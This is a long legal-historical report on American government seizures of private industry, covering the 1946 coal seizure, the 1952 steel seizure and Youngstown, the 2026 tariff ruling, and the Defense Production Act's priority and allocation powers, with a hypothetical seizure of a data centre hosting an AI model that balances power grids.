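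On 4 December Goldsborough fined the union $3.5 million and Lewis $10,000 for contempt. Three days later Lewis called off the strike and sent the miners back on the existing terms until 31 March. The union had not yet paid anything, because the court had suspended the judgments during the appeal. The prospect of further penalties probably mattered as much as the fine. Truman had also been due to speak to the country by radio about the strike on the evening of 8 December.

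The strike might have ended sooner. Wieck cites the newspaper columnist Victor Riesel, who reported that Lewis and the owners were close to a settlement on 3 December but dropped it when the White House let them know that Truman wanted Lewis "slapped down" in court first.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided the appeal, *United States v. United Mine Workers*, on 6 March 1947. The union relied on the Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932, which barred federal courts from issuing most injunctions in labour disputes. The justices held, five to four, that the Act did not apply because seizure had made the government the miners' employer. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that Congress meant a seized mine to be, for the purposes of production, a government facility "as if the Government held full title and ownership". The managers' continued presence did not change this, because the government could remove them.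 Vinson also quoted Lewis, who had described the miners as men serving the government.

The contempt convictions had broader support, with seven justices voting to uphold them. Five of the seven held that the union had to obey the order until a court set it aside, even if it later proved invalid. Justice Felix Frankfurter took that view, although he thought that the Norris–LaGuardia Act did apply and that the government was not running the mines as an ordinary employer would.

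The Court left Lewis's fine at $10,000 but reduced the union's to $700,000. The union would owe another $2.8 million only if it failed to withdraw the strike notice within five days of the Court's formal mandate. Lewis withdrew the notice on 19 March. Divided among about 400,000 miners, the $700,000 came to $1.75 each, less than the Krug–Lewis agreement had added to a miner's daily pay.

The miners kept much of what the government had given them. When the 1943 Act expired on 30 June 1947, the government returned the mines to their owners after thirteen months, and that year's contract again gave the union major concessions on safety and welfare, according to Brinley. He also traces the Taft–Hartley Act's new restrictions on unions, passed in 1947, partly to this conflict. That Act let a president seek an injunction against a strike without seizing anything. In April 1948, with the mines in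 private hands, Goldsborough fined the union another $1.4 million and Lewis $20,000, according to *Government Hits Mine Union with Huge Fine for ‘Contempt’* (Preis, 1948), an article in a socialist newspaper that sided with the miners.

### Why some seizures restored production quickly

Some seizures got people back to work almost at once. When the Army reached Montgomery Ward's Detroit stores in December 1944, pickets abandoned their 19-day-old line and marched away waving American flags. The Army had been instructed to carry out the War Labor Board orders that Avery had refused to obey, which promised 2,200 Detroit employees about $500,000 in back pay. The coal strike of May 1946 likewise ended once the government accepted terms that the owners had rejected. In both cases, seizure gave the government legal authority to bargain with the workers and direct the managers, and the government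 was willing to settle.

Seizure alone worked less well when it was the workers who rejected the government's terms. In June 1943 and November 1946, miners walked out even though the government already held the mines. The contempt fines succeeded in 1946 because a court could collect from Lewis and the union, and the miners would go back when Lewis told them to. A judge would have had more trouble with 400,000 people who had each decided separately to stay home. Automation reduces the number of people who can withhold work, but it leaves open whether an AI system or its provider could do so instead.

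The coal mines may not be typical, since they became famous partly because the seizures went badly. Blackman lists some disputes that ended during government possession and others that did not. Seizing a single factory with a stubborn employer may often have been much easier.

Even a successful seizure could make later disputes harder to settle. Van Kleeck argued that owners and miners felt less responsibility for reaching agreement once they knew the government might step in. The events of December 1946 support her argument. Northern owners wanted to resume talks with the union, but southern owners preferred to wait for the Supreme Court and a new Congress.

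### Pewee Coal and the cost of temporary seizure

The Pewee Coal Company's mine was among those Ickes seized in 1943. The government held it from 1 May to 12 October, and the mine lost $36,128.96 in that time. Pewee sued for the whole loss under the Fifth Amendment. The Court of Claims awarded only $2,241.26, the part it attributed to government operation. Most of this was extra vacation pay and similar benefits that the War Labor Board had ordered. Pewee accepted the result, but the government appealed, arguing that it had never really taken the mine.

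In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that its seizure of the mine was only a pretence. Justice Hugo Black cited the formal order, the flags and placards, and the managers' agreement to act as government agents. The government's argument was also hard to reconcile with its position in 1947, when it persuaded the Court that a similar seizure had made it the miners' employer. A temporary seizure can therefore be a taking even if the owner's managers stay, as long as the government has assumed possession and control.

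The justices disagreed about who should bear the losses. Black and three others reasoned that whoever runs a business is entitled to its profits and must bear its losses, unless the parties agree otherwise. They considered it irrelevant that Pewee might have lost more without the seizure. If Pewee had appealed, their rule could have entitled it to the full $36,128.96, unless it had agreed to bear the rest.

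Justice Stanley Reed thought this rule would be disastrous if the government had to take over a railroad that always lost money. He would have made the government pay only for losses it had caused, which here meant the $2,241.26. The four dissenting justices would have awarded nothing, because Pewee had not shown that it could have run the mine without making the same concessions to its workers. With Reed's vote, the Court upheld the award five to four, but no majority agreed that the government must bear all the losses of a business it seizes.

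In 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close. Their owners later sued for compensation for losing the right to operate them, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1958 that the order was not a taking and that the government owed them nothing.

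## The steel seizure of 1952 and the Youngstown ruling

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the steel mills as a national strike threatened, even though the War Labor Disputes Act, which he had used to seize the coal mines, had expired almost five years earlier. Eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to seize the mills. The case is still the leading American authority on whether a president can take over private businesses without permission from Congress.

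### The wage and price dispute

Most of the steelworkers' contracts expired on 31 December 1951. Herlihy, Tabroff and Willis (1953) trace the dispute in *Analysis of Work Stoppages During 1952*, a Labor Department bulletin. The union wanted a general raise of 15 cents an hour, with more for higher grades, and a union shop, which would require every worker to join the union. The government controlled both wages and prices because of the war. The companies made no counter-offer on pay, and officials would not promise to allow price increases to cover higher wages.

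On 22 December Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could recommend terms but not impose them. The union postponed its strike several times while it waited. In March the board proposed raises that would reach 17.5 cents an hour by January 1953, along with better holiday and shift pay and some form of union shop. The union accepted the proposal, but the companies refused it.

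Truman blamed the companies. In his broadcast of 8 April he said they were making about $19.50 on every ton of steel, compared with a little over $11 before the war. He put the cost of the board's proposals at $4 or $5 a ton. The price-control law already entitled the companies to a price increase of nearly $3 a ton, but according to Truman they wanted $12. The companies denied asking for that much. Truman's mobilization director, Charles E. Wilson, also thought the proposed raises would threaten the economy's stability, and he resigned at the end of March.

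### Executive Order 10340

Truman signed the seizure order on 8 April, a few hours before the strike was due to begin. Its title, as given in the Truman Library's *Executive Order 10340*, directs the secretary of commerce to "take possession of and operate" the plants of certain steel companies. The order relied on the president's authority under "the Constitution and laws of the United States" and as commander in chief, without naming a statute.

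The order changed little inside the mills. Managers were to carry on as before, collecting and paying out money in their companies' names, and the companies could still pay dividends. Truman told the country that management and labor would both "be working for the Government", and the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, gained the power to set wages and working conditions. According to a photograph caption from the Truman Library (1952), Sawyer signed orders to 74 companies. He called on their presidents to serve as operating managers for the United States, and they obeyed under protest.

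The union called off the strike. Sawyer needed no expertise in steelmaking to keep the mills running, because the workers welcomed the seizure and the owners preferred to fight it in court. The owners feared that he would use his new power over wages. Once they had their mills back, they would find it very hard to withdraw a raise that the government had granted in May.

### From the district court to the Supreme Court

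On 9 April, a federal judge refused to block the seizure. Bargaining failed again, and Sawyer announced that he would negotiate terms with the union himself. The companies returned to court, this time before Judge David Pine.

According to the ABA Journal, government lawyers told Pine that a president has unlimited power in a national crisis and may decide what counts as one. They added that the courts had accepted this by staying silent for decades. Pine answered that, on this theory, "several repetitive, unchallenged, illegal acts sanctify those committed thereafter". He ruled against the government on 29 April, and the steelworkers walked out at once. An appeals court suspended his order the next day, and the strikers returned to work on 2 May at Truman's request.

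Truman then warned both sides that he would order a raise if they did not settle quickly. The Supreme Court took the case within days. It left the mills under government control but barred any change in wages until it had ruled, which took away the government's main means of ending the dispute.

The government also argued that the companies did not need an injunction because they could sue for compensation later. Justice Hugo Black replied that earlier cases cast doubt on whether an owner could recover anything from the United States when an official seized property without legal authority. A company that could not recover anything would be worse off than Pewee Coal, which had recovered part of its losses.

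### The ruling and the strike

On 2 June the Court ruled six to three against the government, which gave up the mills immediately. The steelworkers struck again the same day. About 560,000 of them stayed out for 53 days, until the union and six large companies reached an agreement on 24 July. A few smaller mills remained idle until late August.

The strike accounted for roughly 24 million of the 59.1 million working days that Americans lost to strikes in 1952. The companies estimated the loss at about $10 million in wages and 260,000 tons of steel a day. The Army's largest shell-making plant closed for lack of steel, and the secretary of defense warned that the defence programme was "grinding to a halt". Truman had been right about the effects of a long shutdown, although the worst of them took weeks to appear.

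On 10 June Truman asked Congress in person for a law allowing him to seize the mills. In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Steel Strike*, Truman (1952) recalled that he had invited Congress on 9 April to choose a different solution. Congress refused to pass such a law and recommended that he use the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 instead, but he did not use it.

The settlement gave the workers a raise and better holiday pay. The two sides compromised on the union shop by requiring new employees to apply for membership but letting them withdraw between their fifteenth and thirtieth days at work. The government allowed steel prices to rise by an average of $5.65 a ton, almost twice what the price-control law had entitled the companies to before the settlement. In April, Truman had warned that giving the companies a big price increase would wreck price control.

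### The lawful routes Truman passed over

Taft–Hartley gave the president a procedure for strikes that endangered the nation's health or safety. He had to appoint a board of inquiry, wait for its report, and then ask a court for an injunction, which could delay the strike for up to 80 days. If the dispute was still unsettled, he had to report to Congress and could recommend further action.

Truman objected that the mills would stand idle for a week or two while the board worked. He also pointed out that the union had already delayed its strike for 99 days. EBSCO's *Steel mill closure* adds that he thought it unfair to make the men work another 80 days without a raise, and that he did not want to anger the unions in an election year. The unions hated the Act, which Congress had passed over his veto.

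Later that year Truman used the Taft–Hartley procedure against about 1,600 strikers at a locomotive company's plant in Dunkirk, New York, which made pipe for the atomic energy programme. He invoked the Act on 3 December, the board reported on the 11th, and a court ordered an end to the strike on the 12th, so his estimate of the delay was about right. But the Act also covers threatened strikes, so he could have appointed a board in late March, when the steel companies rejected the proposed settlement, and perhaps had an injunction ready by 8 April.

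The other routes involved taking property. Truman could have placed compulsory military orders for steel under the 1948 law and seized any mill that failed to deliver. Justice Tom Clark noted that the government never explained why it had not done this. This method could be quick. On 13 September 1918, officials served a compulsory order on an enamelling company in Pennsylvania and seized its plant the same day. The government could also have requisitioned the mills under the Defense Production Act, but its lawyers called that procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

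These laws hurt Truman's case because they made it hard to argue that he was filling a gap in the law. Congress had already considered strikes in essential industries and chosen how to deal with them. During the debate on Taft–Hartley, the House voted down, by more than three to one, an amendment that would have let the president seize an industry to protect public health and security. Justice Felix Frankfurter thought Congress had withheld that power as clearly as if it had written a ban into the Act.

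### Black's opinion for the Court

Black wrote the opinion of the Court, which FindLaw reprints with the six others in the case. He reasoned that a president's power to seize property must come either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government did not claim that any statute authorised this seizure, so Black turned to the Constitution.

The government relied first on the president's role as commander in chief. Black accepted that military commanders have broad powers where there is fighting, but he would not extend them to labour disputes in American factories. He wrote that keeping production going was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". The government also cited the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Black answered that the power to execute laws does not include the power to make them, and that Truman's order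 resembled a statute because it gave reasons for a policy, laid down rules, and authorised an official to make more.

Truman's lawyers said that earlier presidents had seized businesses without asking Congress. Black replied that, even if they had, Congress had not lost its power to make the laws. He did not doubt that Congress could have authorised the seizure.

Justice William O. Douglas reached the same result through the Fifth Amendment. He reasoned that a seizure is a taking, so the government must pay for it, and only Congress can raise the money. A president who seizes property on his own therefore commits the country to a debt that he has no power to pay. Douglas also warned that a later president could use the same power to prevent a wage increase.

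### Jackson's three categories

Lawyers now cite Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion more often than Black's. Jackson thought a president's powers grew or shrank depending on what Congress had said on the subject. He sorted the possibilities into three groups, which he admitted were "somewhat over-simplified".

| What Congress has done | The president's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action, expressly or by implication | At its greatest: his own powers plus any that Congress can delegate | Wilson's seizure of the railroads under the 1916 Act |
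| Said nothing either way | Uncertain, in a "zone of twilight" where both may have power | Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court, before Congress approved it in 1863 |
| Opposed the action, expressly or by implication | At its "lowest ebb": only those powers that Congress cannot limit | Franklin Roosevelt's removal of a federal trade commissioner, which the Supreme Court ruled unlawful in 1935 |

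Jackson himself gave the Lincoln and Roosevelt examples. He wrote that anyone challenging a seizure in the first group would face a heavy burden, because a court would presume the seizure valid. In the second group, the outcome would probably depend more on events than on legal theory. In the third, a president could win only if the Constitution gave him a power over the subject that Congress could not limit.

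The steel seizure did not fit the first group, because the government conceded that no statute authorised it. Jackson wrote that it did not fit the second either, because Congress had not left seizure "an open field" but had provided other methods, which Truman chose not to use. That left the third group, and Jackson found that the president had no constitutional power, beyond the reach of Congress, to seize private industry.

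Justice Jackson had to distinguish the steel seizure from one he had defended in June 1941 as Roosevelt's attorney general, when the government seized a strikebound aircraft plant in Inglewood, California. He said that the owners of that plant had all but consented, that it had binding contracts with the government, and that Congress had authorised the seizure of plants that refused government orders. He added that, in any case, his earlier advocacy should not bind him as a judge.

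### Vinson's dissent

Chief Justice Fred Vinson's dissent, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, began with the wartime emergency. American forces had suffered more than 108,000 casualties in Korea. The defense secretary had sworn that a steel stoppage would quickly cut weapons and ammunition production, and the companies had offered no evidence against this. Congress had ordered a military build-up and price controls, so in Vinson's view Truman was carrying out its laws by keeping steel in production without a large price increase. Truman had reported to Congress the morning after the seizure and promised to accept its decision.

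Much of Vinson's dissent recounts cases in which presidents acted without prior authorization from Congress. Lincoln seized the railway and telegraph lines into Washington before Congress passed a law on the subject. Taft withdrew public oil lands from sale in 1909, although a statute had opened them to buyers, and the Supreme Court upheld the withdrawal. Before the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, Roosevelt took over the Inglewood plant, a shipbuilder, an aircraft-parts plant, five more companies and the coal mines. Vinson concluded that Congress and the courts had accepted a power of temporary seizure throughout American history.

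Vinson's list of precedents is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Wilson's railroad seizure rested on a statute. Taft's order concerned land that the government already owned. Lincoln acted during a rebellion, with the capital at risk. Roosevelt's wartime seizures are closer to Truman's, but Vinson acknowledged that no such seizure had been directly tested in the Supreme Court. The list shows that presidents had taken such actions and that Congress had tolerated them, mostly before 1947, when Congress rejected a general seizure power.

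Vinson's better point is the practical one that someone must decide what happens if steel production is about to stop at midnight and Congress is slow to act. He complained that the majority had reduced the president to a "messenger-boy" who could only send Congress a recommendation.

### What the Court decided and left open

The Court decided that Truman lacked authority to seize the steel mills, but all six justices in the majority accepted that Congress could have provided for a seizure.

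The justices in the majority disagreed about whether the president could have acted if Congress had been silent. Black and Douglas would still have required a statute. Clark believed that the Constitution gave the president extensive authority in a grave emergency, unless Congress had laid down a procedure for dealing with it. Justice Harold Burton left open what the president could do in an imminent invasion or attack. Frankfurter did not decide whether the president could seize property for a short, fixed period that would end automatically unless Congress approved the seizure.

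In 1981 the Court again considered a president's power to act without a clear statute, in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*. To free American hostages in Iran, the United States had agreed to end its citizens' lawsuits against the Iranian government and send their claims to an international tribunal. The Court found that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 let the president block and transfer Iranian assets but not suspend the claims. It upheld the suspension anyway, because presidents had long settled claims against foreign governments and Congress had accepted the practice.

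The 1981 decision shows how a president can win in Jackson's second group. It offers less support for seizing a factory, because presidents have long settled disputes with foreign governments, while running steel mills is not an old presidential function. The justices also said repeatedly that they were deciding only the case before them.

### The 2026 tariff ruling and clear statutory words

President Trump relied on the same 1977 Act in 2025 to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. He declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and at one point raised the total rate on most Chinese goods to 145 percent. The Act lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (20 February 2026) that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. The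 Act's long list of powers never mentions tariffs or duties, and the government could not identify any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax.

Chief Justice John Roberts gave a further reason, which only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. Under the major questions doctrine, the government must point to "clear congressional authorization" before a court will read a statute as giving the executive a power of vast economic or political importance. In 2023 the Court used the doctrine to stop President Biden's administration from cancelling $430 billion of student debt under an emergency law. Roberts saw no reason to relax it for tariffs, and quoted Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He wrote that dozens of emergencies under the 1977 Act were still in force, including the one declared over the Iranian hostages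 more than four decades earlier.

The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes the Court as split into three camps. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues voted with Roberts but thought an ordinary reading of the Act was enough, without the major questions doctrine. Gorsuch teased Kagan's group for using much of the doctrine's reasoning while declining to name it. The dissenters would have upheld the tariffs and argued that the doctrine should not apply in foreign affairs.

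A court that followed Roberts's method would doubt that Congress had granted a power of seizure through a general word like "regulate". Roberts observed that when Congress lets presidents impose tariffs, it does so in plain words and sets limits on the power. It has done the same with seizures. Frankfurter counted at least 16 laws since 1916 that allowed the executive to seize production, transport, communications or storage facilities, and every one included restrictions.

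### An order to seize a data centre

Suppose a company owns a data centre in Ohio that hosts an AI model several power companies use to balance their grids. During a payment dispute, the company says it will switch the model off at midnight on Friday. The president orders the energy secretary to take possession of the building and tells the managers to keep it running. If the company sued, the result would depend heavily on what Congress had said.

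If an act of Congress allowed the president to take possession of any data centre needed to keep electricity flowing, for up to 90 days and with payment, a seizure order under it would fall into Jackson's first group, and the act's plain wording would satisfy the major questions doctrine. The company could still argue that the grid did not need its data centre, that the 90 days had run out or that the payment was too low. If the act instead let the president "regulate computing services" in an emergency, the government would have a much weaker case after 2026, and might have to defend the seizure as if there were no statute.

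If Congress had passed no law on the subject, the government would stress the danger of a blackout and cite past seizures that Congress had tolerated. The company would answer that a commercial dispute is not an armed attack, and that Congress could have legislated before Friday. The president's chances would be better if his order expired within a week unless Congress approved it, because Frankfurter left that possibility open. But the company might also argue that Congress had not been silent, because its existing laws on seizing factories and dams could imply that it wanted to decide for itself which kinds of property a president may take.

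Finally, suppose that Congress considered a bill to allow seizures of data centres, voted it down, and gave the president a right to seek a 60-day injunction against a shutdown. This is very close to *Youngstown*. If the president seized the data centres anyway, he would probably lose in court, so he should ask for the injunction instead.

Even if the president won in court, the energy secretary would depend on managers who, unlike Sawyer's, might resign.

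### How much the ruling checked emergency power

In an essay for the Independent Institute, Robert Higgs argues that *Youngstown* did not significantly check the emergency powers governments exercise in practice. By his reading, only Black and Douglas flatly rejected an inherent presidential power to seize the industry. Clark and the three dissenters accepted some such power, and Jackson stressed how easily Congress could grant emergency powers. Higgs concludes that private property remained as vulnerable as before.

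The Youngstown ruling protected Congress's share in the decision to seize property, but it doesn't help a company that loses its plant under a valid statute. Congress has passed many statutes granting emergency powers. Justice Jackson noted in his concurrence that the attorney general had listed 99 grants of emergency or wartime power in 1939. Even a president who eventually loses in court can keep property or money for a while. Truman held the steel mills for eight weeks, and Trump collected his tariffs for about a year.

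Higgs's case is weaker on what presidents can do alone. His count of the justices understates how close Jackson's view was to Black's. Jackson wrote that a president has no military prerogative to seize property "without support of law", however essential that property is to the armed forces. Higgs also says that Truman did not ask Congress to authorise the seizure. That is true before 8 April, but Truman invited Congress to act on 9 April, asked it later that month to approve or disapprove, and requested seizure powers in June.

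Truman returned the mills on the day of the ruling, during the Korean War, knowing that a strike would follow. When Congress refused him a new law, he did not seize them again. Officials reportedly considered taking some plants under the Selective Service Act of 1948, which would have given him a statute to cite. No president since has seized an entire American industry, although large strikes have also become rarer and the Taft–Hartley Act offers an alternative. In the tariff case, the government conceded that the president had no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime and relied entirely on the wording of one Act.

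## The Defense Production Act, from requisition to priority orders

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. The Act originally let the government requisition property, but Truman's lawyers rejected that power as too cumbersome for the steel mills in 1952, and Congress let it lapse a year later. The Act is still the main American law for steering private industry in an emergency, but the government now uses it mostly to tell companies which orders to fill first or to pay them to produce more.

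### The seven titles of 1950

| Title | Powers in 1950 | Outcome in 1953 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priority orders and allocation | Renewed, with less control over civilian markets |
| II | Requisition of property | Lapsed |
| III | Loans and purchases to expand production | Renewed |
| IV | Price and wage controls | Lapsed |
| V | Settlement of labor disputes | Lapsed |
| VI | Controls on consumer and real estate credit | Lapsed |
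| VII | Definitions, administration and the expiry date | Renewed |

Title II let the president take equipment, materials or facilities, or only the use of them. He first had to determine that national defence required the property, that the need was too urgent to allow for delay or another source, and that he had exhausted every other means of getting it on fair terms. Title IV provided the wage and price controls behind the steel dispute. Congress renewed only three titles on 30 June 1953, four weeks before the Korean armistice. It formally repealed the other four in 2009, according to the U.S. Code (2023).

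The president can still seize a plant under the separate 1948 law on compulsory orders, but only for military goods. A company that refuses a Defense Production Act order for hospital masks risks prosecution or a court order, but not seizure of its factory.

The Act came to cover more purposes even as it lost powers. In 1950 "national defense" meant the work of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies concerned with defence. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress added emergency preparedness to the definition in 1994, the protection and restoration of infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security in 2009. An order for a transformer to repair a storm-damaged civilian grid can therefore count as national defence.

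### The powers in Title I

The Act's main compulsory powers, priority and allocation, are in section 101 (section 4511 in the U.S. Code). The president can make a company accept a contract "for the purpose of assuring such priority". It is arguable whether that wording lets the government make a company produce something it has never sold.

The allocation power originally covered materials and facilities, and Congress added services in 1991. It could now apply to a trucking company's deliveries or a cloud company's computing time as well as to a stock of copper.

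Since 1953, the president has had to make findings of scarcity and hardship before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The statutory text requires these findings only for such controls, so an ordinary order for missile parts does not need them. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), however, describes them as a condition for any use of Title I.

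A separate subsection on energy, added after the oil shock of the 1970s, lets the president allocate materials, equipment and services, or require suppliers to prioritize certain orders for them, to maximize domestic energy supplies. He must find that they are scarce, critical and essential to work such as producing fuel or maintaining energy facilities, and that the work cannot reasonably go ahead without the order. In January 2001, President Clinton used the Act to make natural gas suppliers keep selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility close to bankruptcy. President George W. Bush kept the orders in force until early February. The suppliers had gas and working pipelines but feared that the utility would not pay, so an order was enough to keep the gas flowing.

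### A priority order from agency to supplier

Several departments share these powers. Commerce covers most industrial goods, Agriculture covers food, Health and Human Services covers medical supplies, and Transportation covers civil transport. Commerce's rules, which the Defense Department and other authorised agencies use for their own orders, begin with the section *Authority* in the Code of Federal Regulations.

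Suppose the Air Force wants 20 radar sets by 1 September from Lakeshore Electronics, an invented company. It marks the contract DO-A7. "DO" is the lower of two priority levels, and "A7" identifies defence electronics. A DO order takes precedence over unrated orders, and a DX order takes precedence over both. The contract must include a delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), an authorised signature, and a statement that Lakeshore has to follow the priority rules.

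Lakeshore has 15 working days to accept or reject the order in writing, or 10 if the rating is DX. In an emergency, the government can demand an answer within 12 hours to prepare for an imminent hazard, or within six hours once disaster has struck. Lakeshore cannot charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. The rules do give it some grounds for refusal, unless Commerce directs otherwise:

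| Circumstance | What the supplier must or may do |
|---|---|
| Filling the order would delay only unrated or lower-rated orders | Must accept |
| It cannot deliver by the required date | Must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet |
| Filling the order would delay an accepted order of equal or higher rating | Must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet |
| The buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment | May reject |
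| It does not supply the item or perform the service | May reject |
| It makes the item only for itself and has filled no orders for it in two years | May reject |
| The buyer makes the item or performs the service itself, and is not the federal government | May reject |
| Accepting would violate another Commerce rule or order under the same laws | May reject |

Lakeshore makes radar sets, so it accepts the order. It has to rearrange its factory only if it could not otherwise finish the Air Force's sets on time. In that case, it must delay an airline's unrated order, even if the airline's sets are nearly ready to ship.

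Lakeshore also needs semiconductors, so it must place its own DO-A7 order with the chip supplier, which must do the same with its suppliers. The Air Force's priority therefore extends to companies that have never dealt with the Air Force. If two orders with the same rating conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date comes first. If Lakeshore cannot resolve a conflict, it can ask Commerce for help, and Commerce can issue a directive that overrides any rating.

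The airline cannot recover damages from Lakeshore for a delay caused by obeying the order. This protection may matter to a supplier as much as any penalty, because without it the company would have to break either a contract or the law.

Wilful violation is a crime with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both, according to *Violations, penalties, and remedies* in the Code of Federal Regulations' emergency management rules. The fine is small for a large manufacturer, but its executives might worry about prison. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. A company that disobeyed the injunction would risk contempt fines, which cost the miners' union $700,000 in 1947.

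### Korean War metals and routine defence orders

The government used allocation most heavily during the Korean War. From July 1951, officials used the Controlled Materials Plan to divide the country's supply of steel, copper and aluminium. Each quarter, federal agencies estimated how much metal their military and civilian programmes would need. A central agency compared the estimates with expected production and gave each programme a share. Manufacturers received allotments from those shares and passed part of them on to subcontractors, which used them to order metal from the mills.

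Officials could thus decide whether steel went into tanks or refrigerators without running a steel mill. The mills were already operating under this plan when Truman seized them in April 1952. But the plan could only allocate the steel that the mills produced, so it could not help when a strike stopped production. The plan ended in mid-1953, and was replaced by a narrower system that reserved metals for military and atomic energy work.

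Priority orders are now routine. Federal agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between the 2018 and 2024 fiscal years, or roughly 350,000 a year, according to a Government Accountability Office figure cited in *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a client note from the law firm Haynes Boone. Most go to companies that have chosen to sell to the military, for goods they already make. The total is good evidence that the government can move its orders ahead of others, but little evidence of what would happen if a company did not want the work.

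### The 2020 ventilator order to General Motors

On 27 March 2020, President Trump told his health secretary to use the Act to make General Motors accept and prioritise orders for ventilators. Earlier that day, GM and Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator manufacturer, had announced plans to build ventilators at GM's plant in Kokomo, Indiana. They had been working together for about a week, and expected to ship the first ventilators in April and eventually to make 10,000 or more a month.

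The health department signed a contract on 8 April to buy 30,000 ventilators from GM for $489.4 million, or about $16,300 each. GM was to deliver 6,132 by 1 June and the rest by the end of August. It met the final deadline, finishing at about the end of August.

The order therefore did not start the project, but it may have sped up the negotiations, which had stalled over price and quantity. The contract gave GM a guaranteed buyer, and the priority rating helped GM and Ventec get parts ahead of other customers. This mattered because a ventilator contains hundreds of parts and every manufacturer wanted the same ones. No one can tell how many of the 30,000 machines GM would have built by August without the order.

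The Act would have been a weaker tool if GM had refused. A supplier can normally reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, and GM had never sold a ventilator. The government could have argued that under the Act a company need only be capable of the work. But GM's capability depended on Ventec's design and on engineers from both companies, and an unwilling company could have taken months to acquire that capability. The government could not have ordered those engineers to do the work, because the Act does not cover employment contracts.

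### A largely untested allocation power

James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, argues that the allocation power is largely untested and that the threat of using it is often enough. A company that expects an order may prefer to negotiate so that it can influence the price and schedule. Officials also have reason to settle, because a court might rule that their power is narrower than companies had assumed. If both sides settle, the power remains untested because no court has to decide how far it extends.

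According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Policy*, the Commerce Department will use allocation only if priority orders cannot meet defence needs, or if relying on them would severely disrupt the civilian economy for a long time. The department must spread the burden fairly among suppliers and cannot ration goods to shoppers. Its allocation orders are binding, and can require a company to reserve capacity for future government orders, limit how much of a material it uses, or stop making one product and switch to another.

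The government has used allocation occasionally since the Cold War. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency restricted exports of respirators, surgical masks and medical gloves to keep them for American hospitals. Officials could enforce this by holding shipments at the border, without the manufacturer's help. The government would need much more cooperation to make a company redesign its product or hand over computing capacity that other customers are using.

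The meatpacking case partly supports Baker's argument about threats. Later that April, as COVID-19 outbreaks closed slaughterhouses, Trump gave the agriculture secretary Title I powers over meat and poultry. Many plants reopened within weeks, although the department did not issue compulsory orders under the Act. But the owners already wanted to reopen, and the main obstacle was that workers were sick or afraid, which an order to a meat company could not change.

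A threat works best on a company that mainly wants better terms. Sewell Avery of Montgomery Ward objected to the policy itself, and he did not back down until soldiers arrived. A company with a similar objection might test the Act in court, a risk the Pentagon had to consider when it threatened to use the Act against the AI developer Anthropic in 2026. The company could argue that a judge should read "allocate" as narrowly as the Supreme Court read "regulate" in the tariff case.

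### Subsidies, voluntary agreements and the 2026 determinations

Title III lets the government lend money, guarantee loans, subsidise production or promise to buy what a company makes. Congress provided $952 million for this between fiscal years 2010 and 2019, by Taxpayers for Common Sense's count. Since 2020, Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for activities under the whole Act, most of it for the pandemic. The Defense Department requested another $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027.

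Title VII contains the definitions and expiry date, along with powers to demand information from companies and to review foreign takeovers. It also lets competitors make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them some antitrust protection, which the railroads' War Board lacked in 1917.

A president can invoke the Act to fund projects without compelling anyone to do anything. On 20 April 2026, with fuel prices rising during the military operation against Iran, Trump issued five memoranda on coal, petroleum, electricity, natural gas and other energy matters. They relied on Title III, so they allowed subsidies and purchases rather than orders to power companies. The Fiscal Times' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Fund Energy Projects* (2026) reports that the money came from the previous year's budget law.

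Trump used Title VII for munitions on 11 June. He found that limited production capacity and fragile supply chains might directly threaten national defense, and let the defense secretary seek voluntary agreements with manufacturers. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* lists rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems among the worst bottlenecks. An agreement could help companies share information about a shortage of igniters, for example, but no company had to sign one.

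In October Trump turned to petroleum again with a memorandum that authorised purchases and financial aid to expand capacity but named no projects, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reports that experts doubted it would reduce fuel prices. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. This year's energy measures mostly fit his description, so they are a poor guide to how the government would use its compulsory powers.

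The administration has also prepared to use those powers over energy. The White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), an executive order of 8 September, lets the interior and energy secretaries each issue priority and allocation orders without the other's agreement. If they disagree about energy, the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body, tries to resolve the dispute, joined by the National Security Council if military operations or defence infrastructure are involved.

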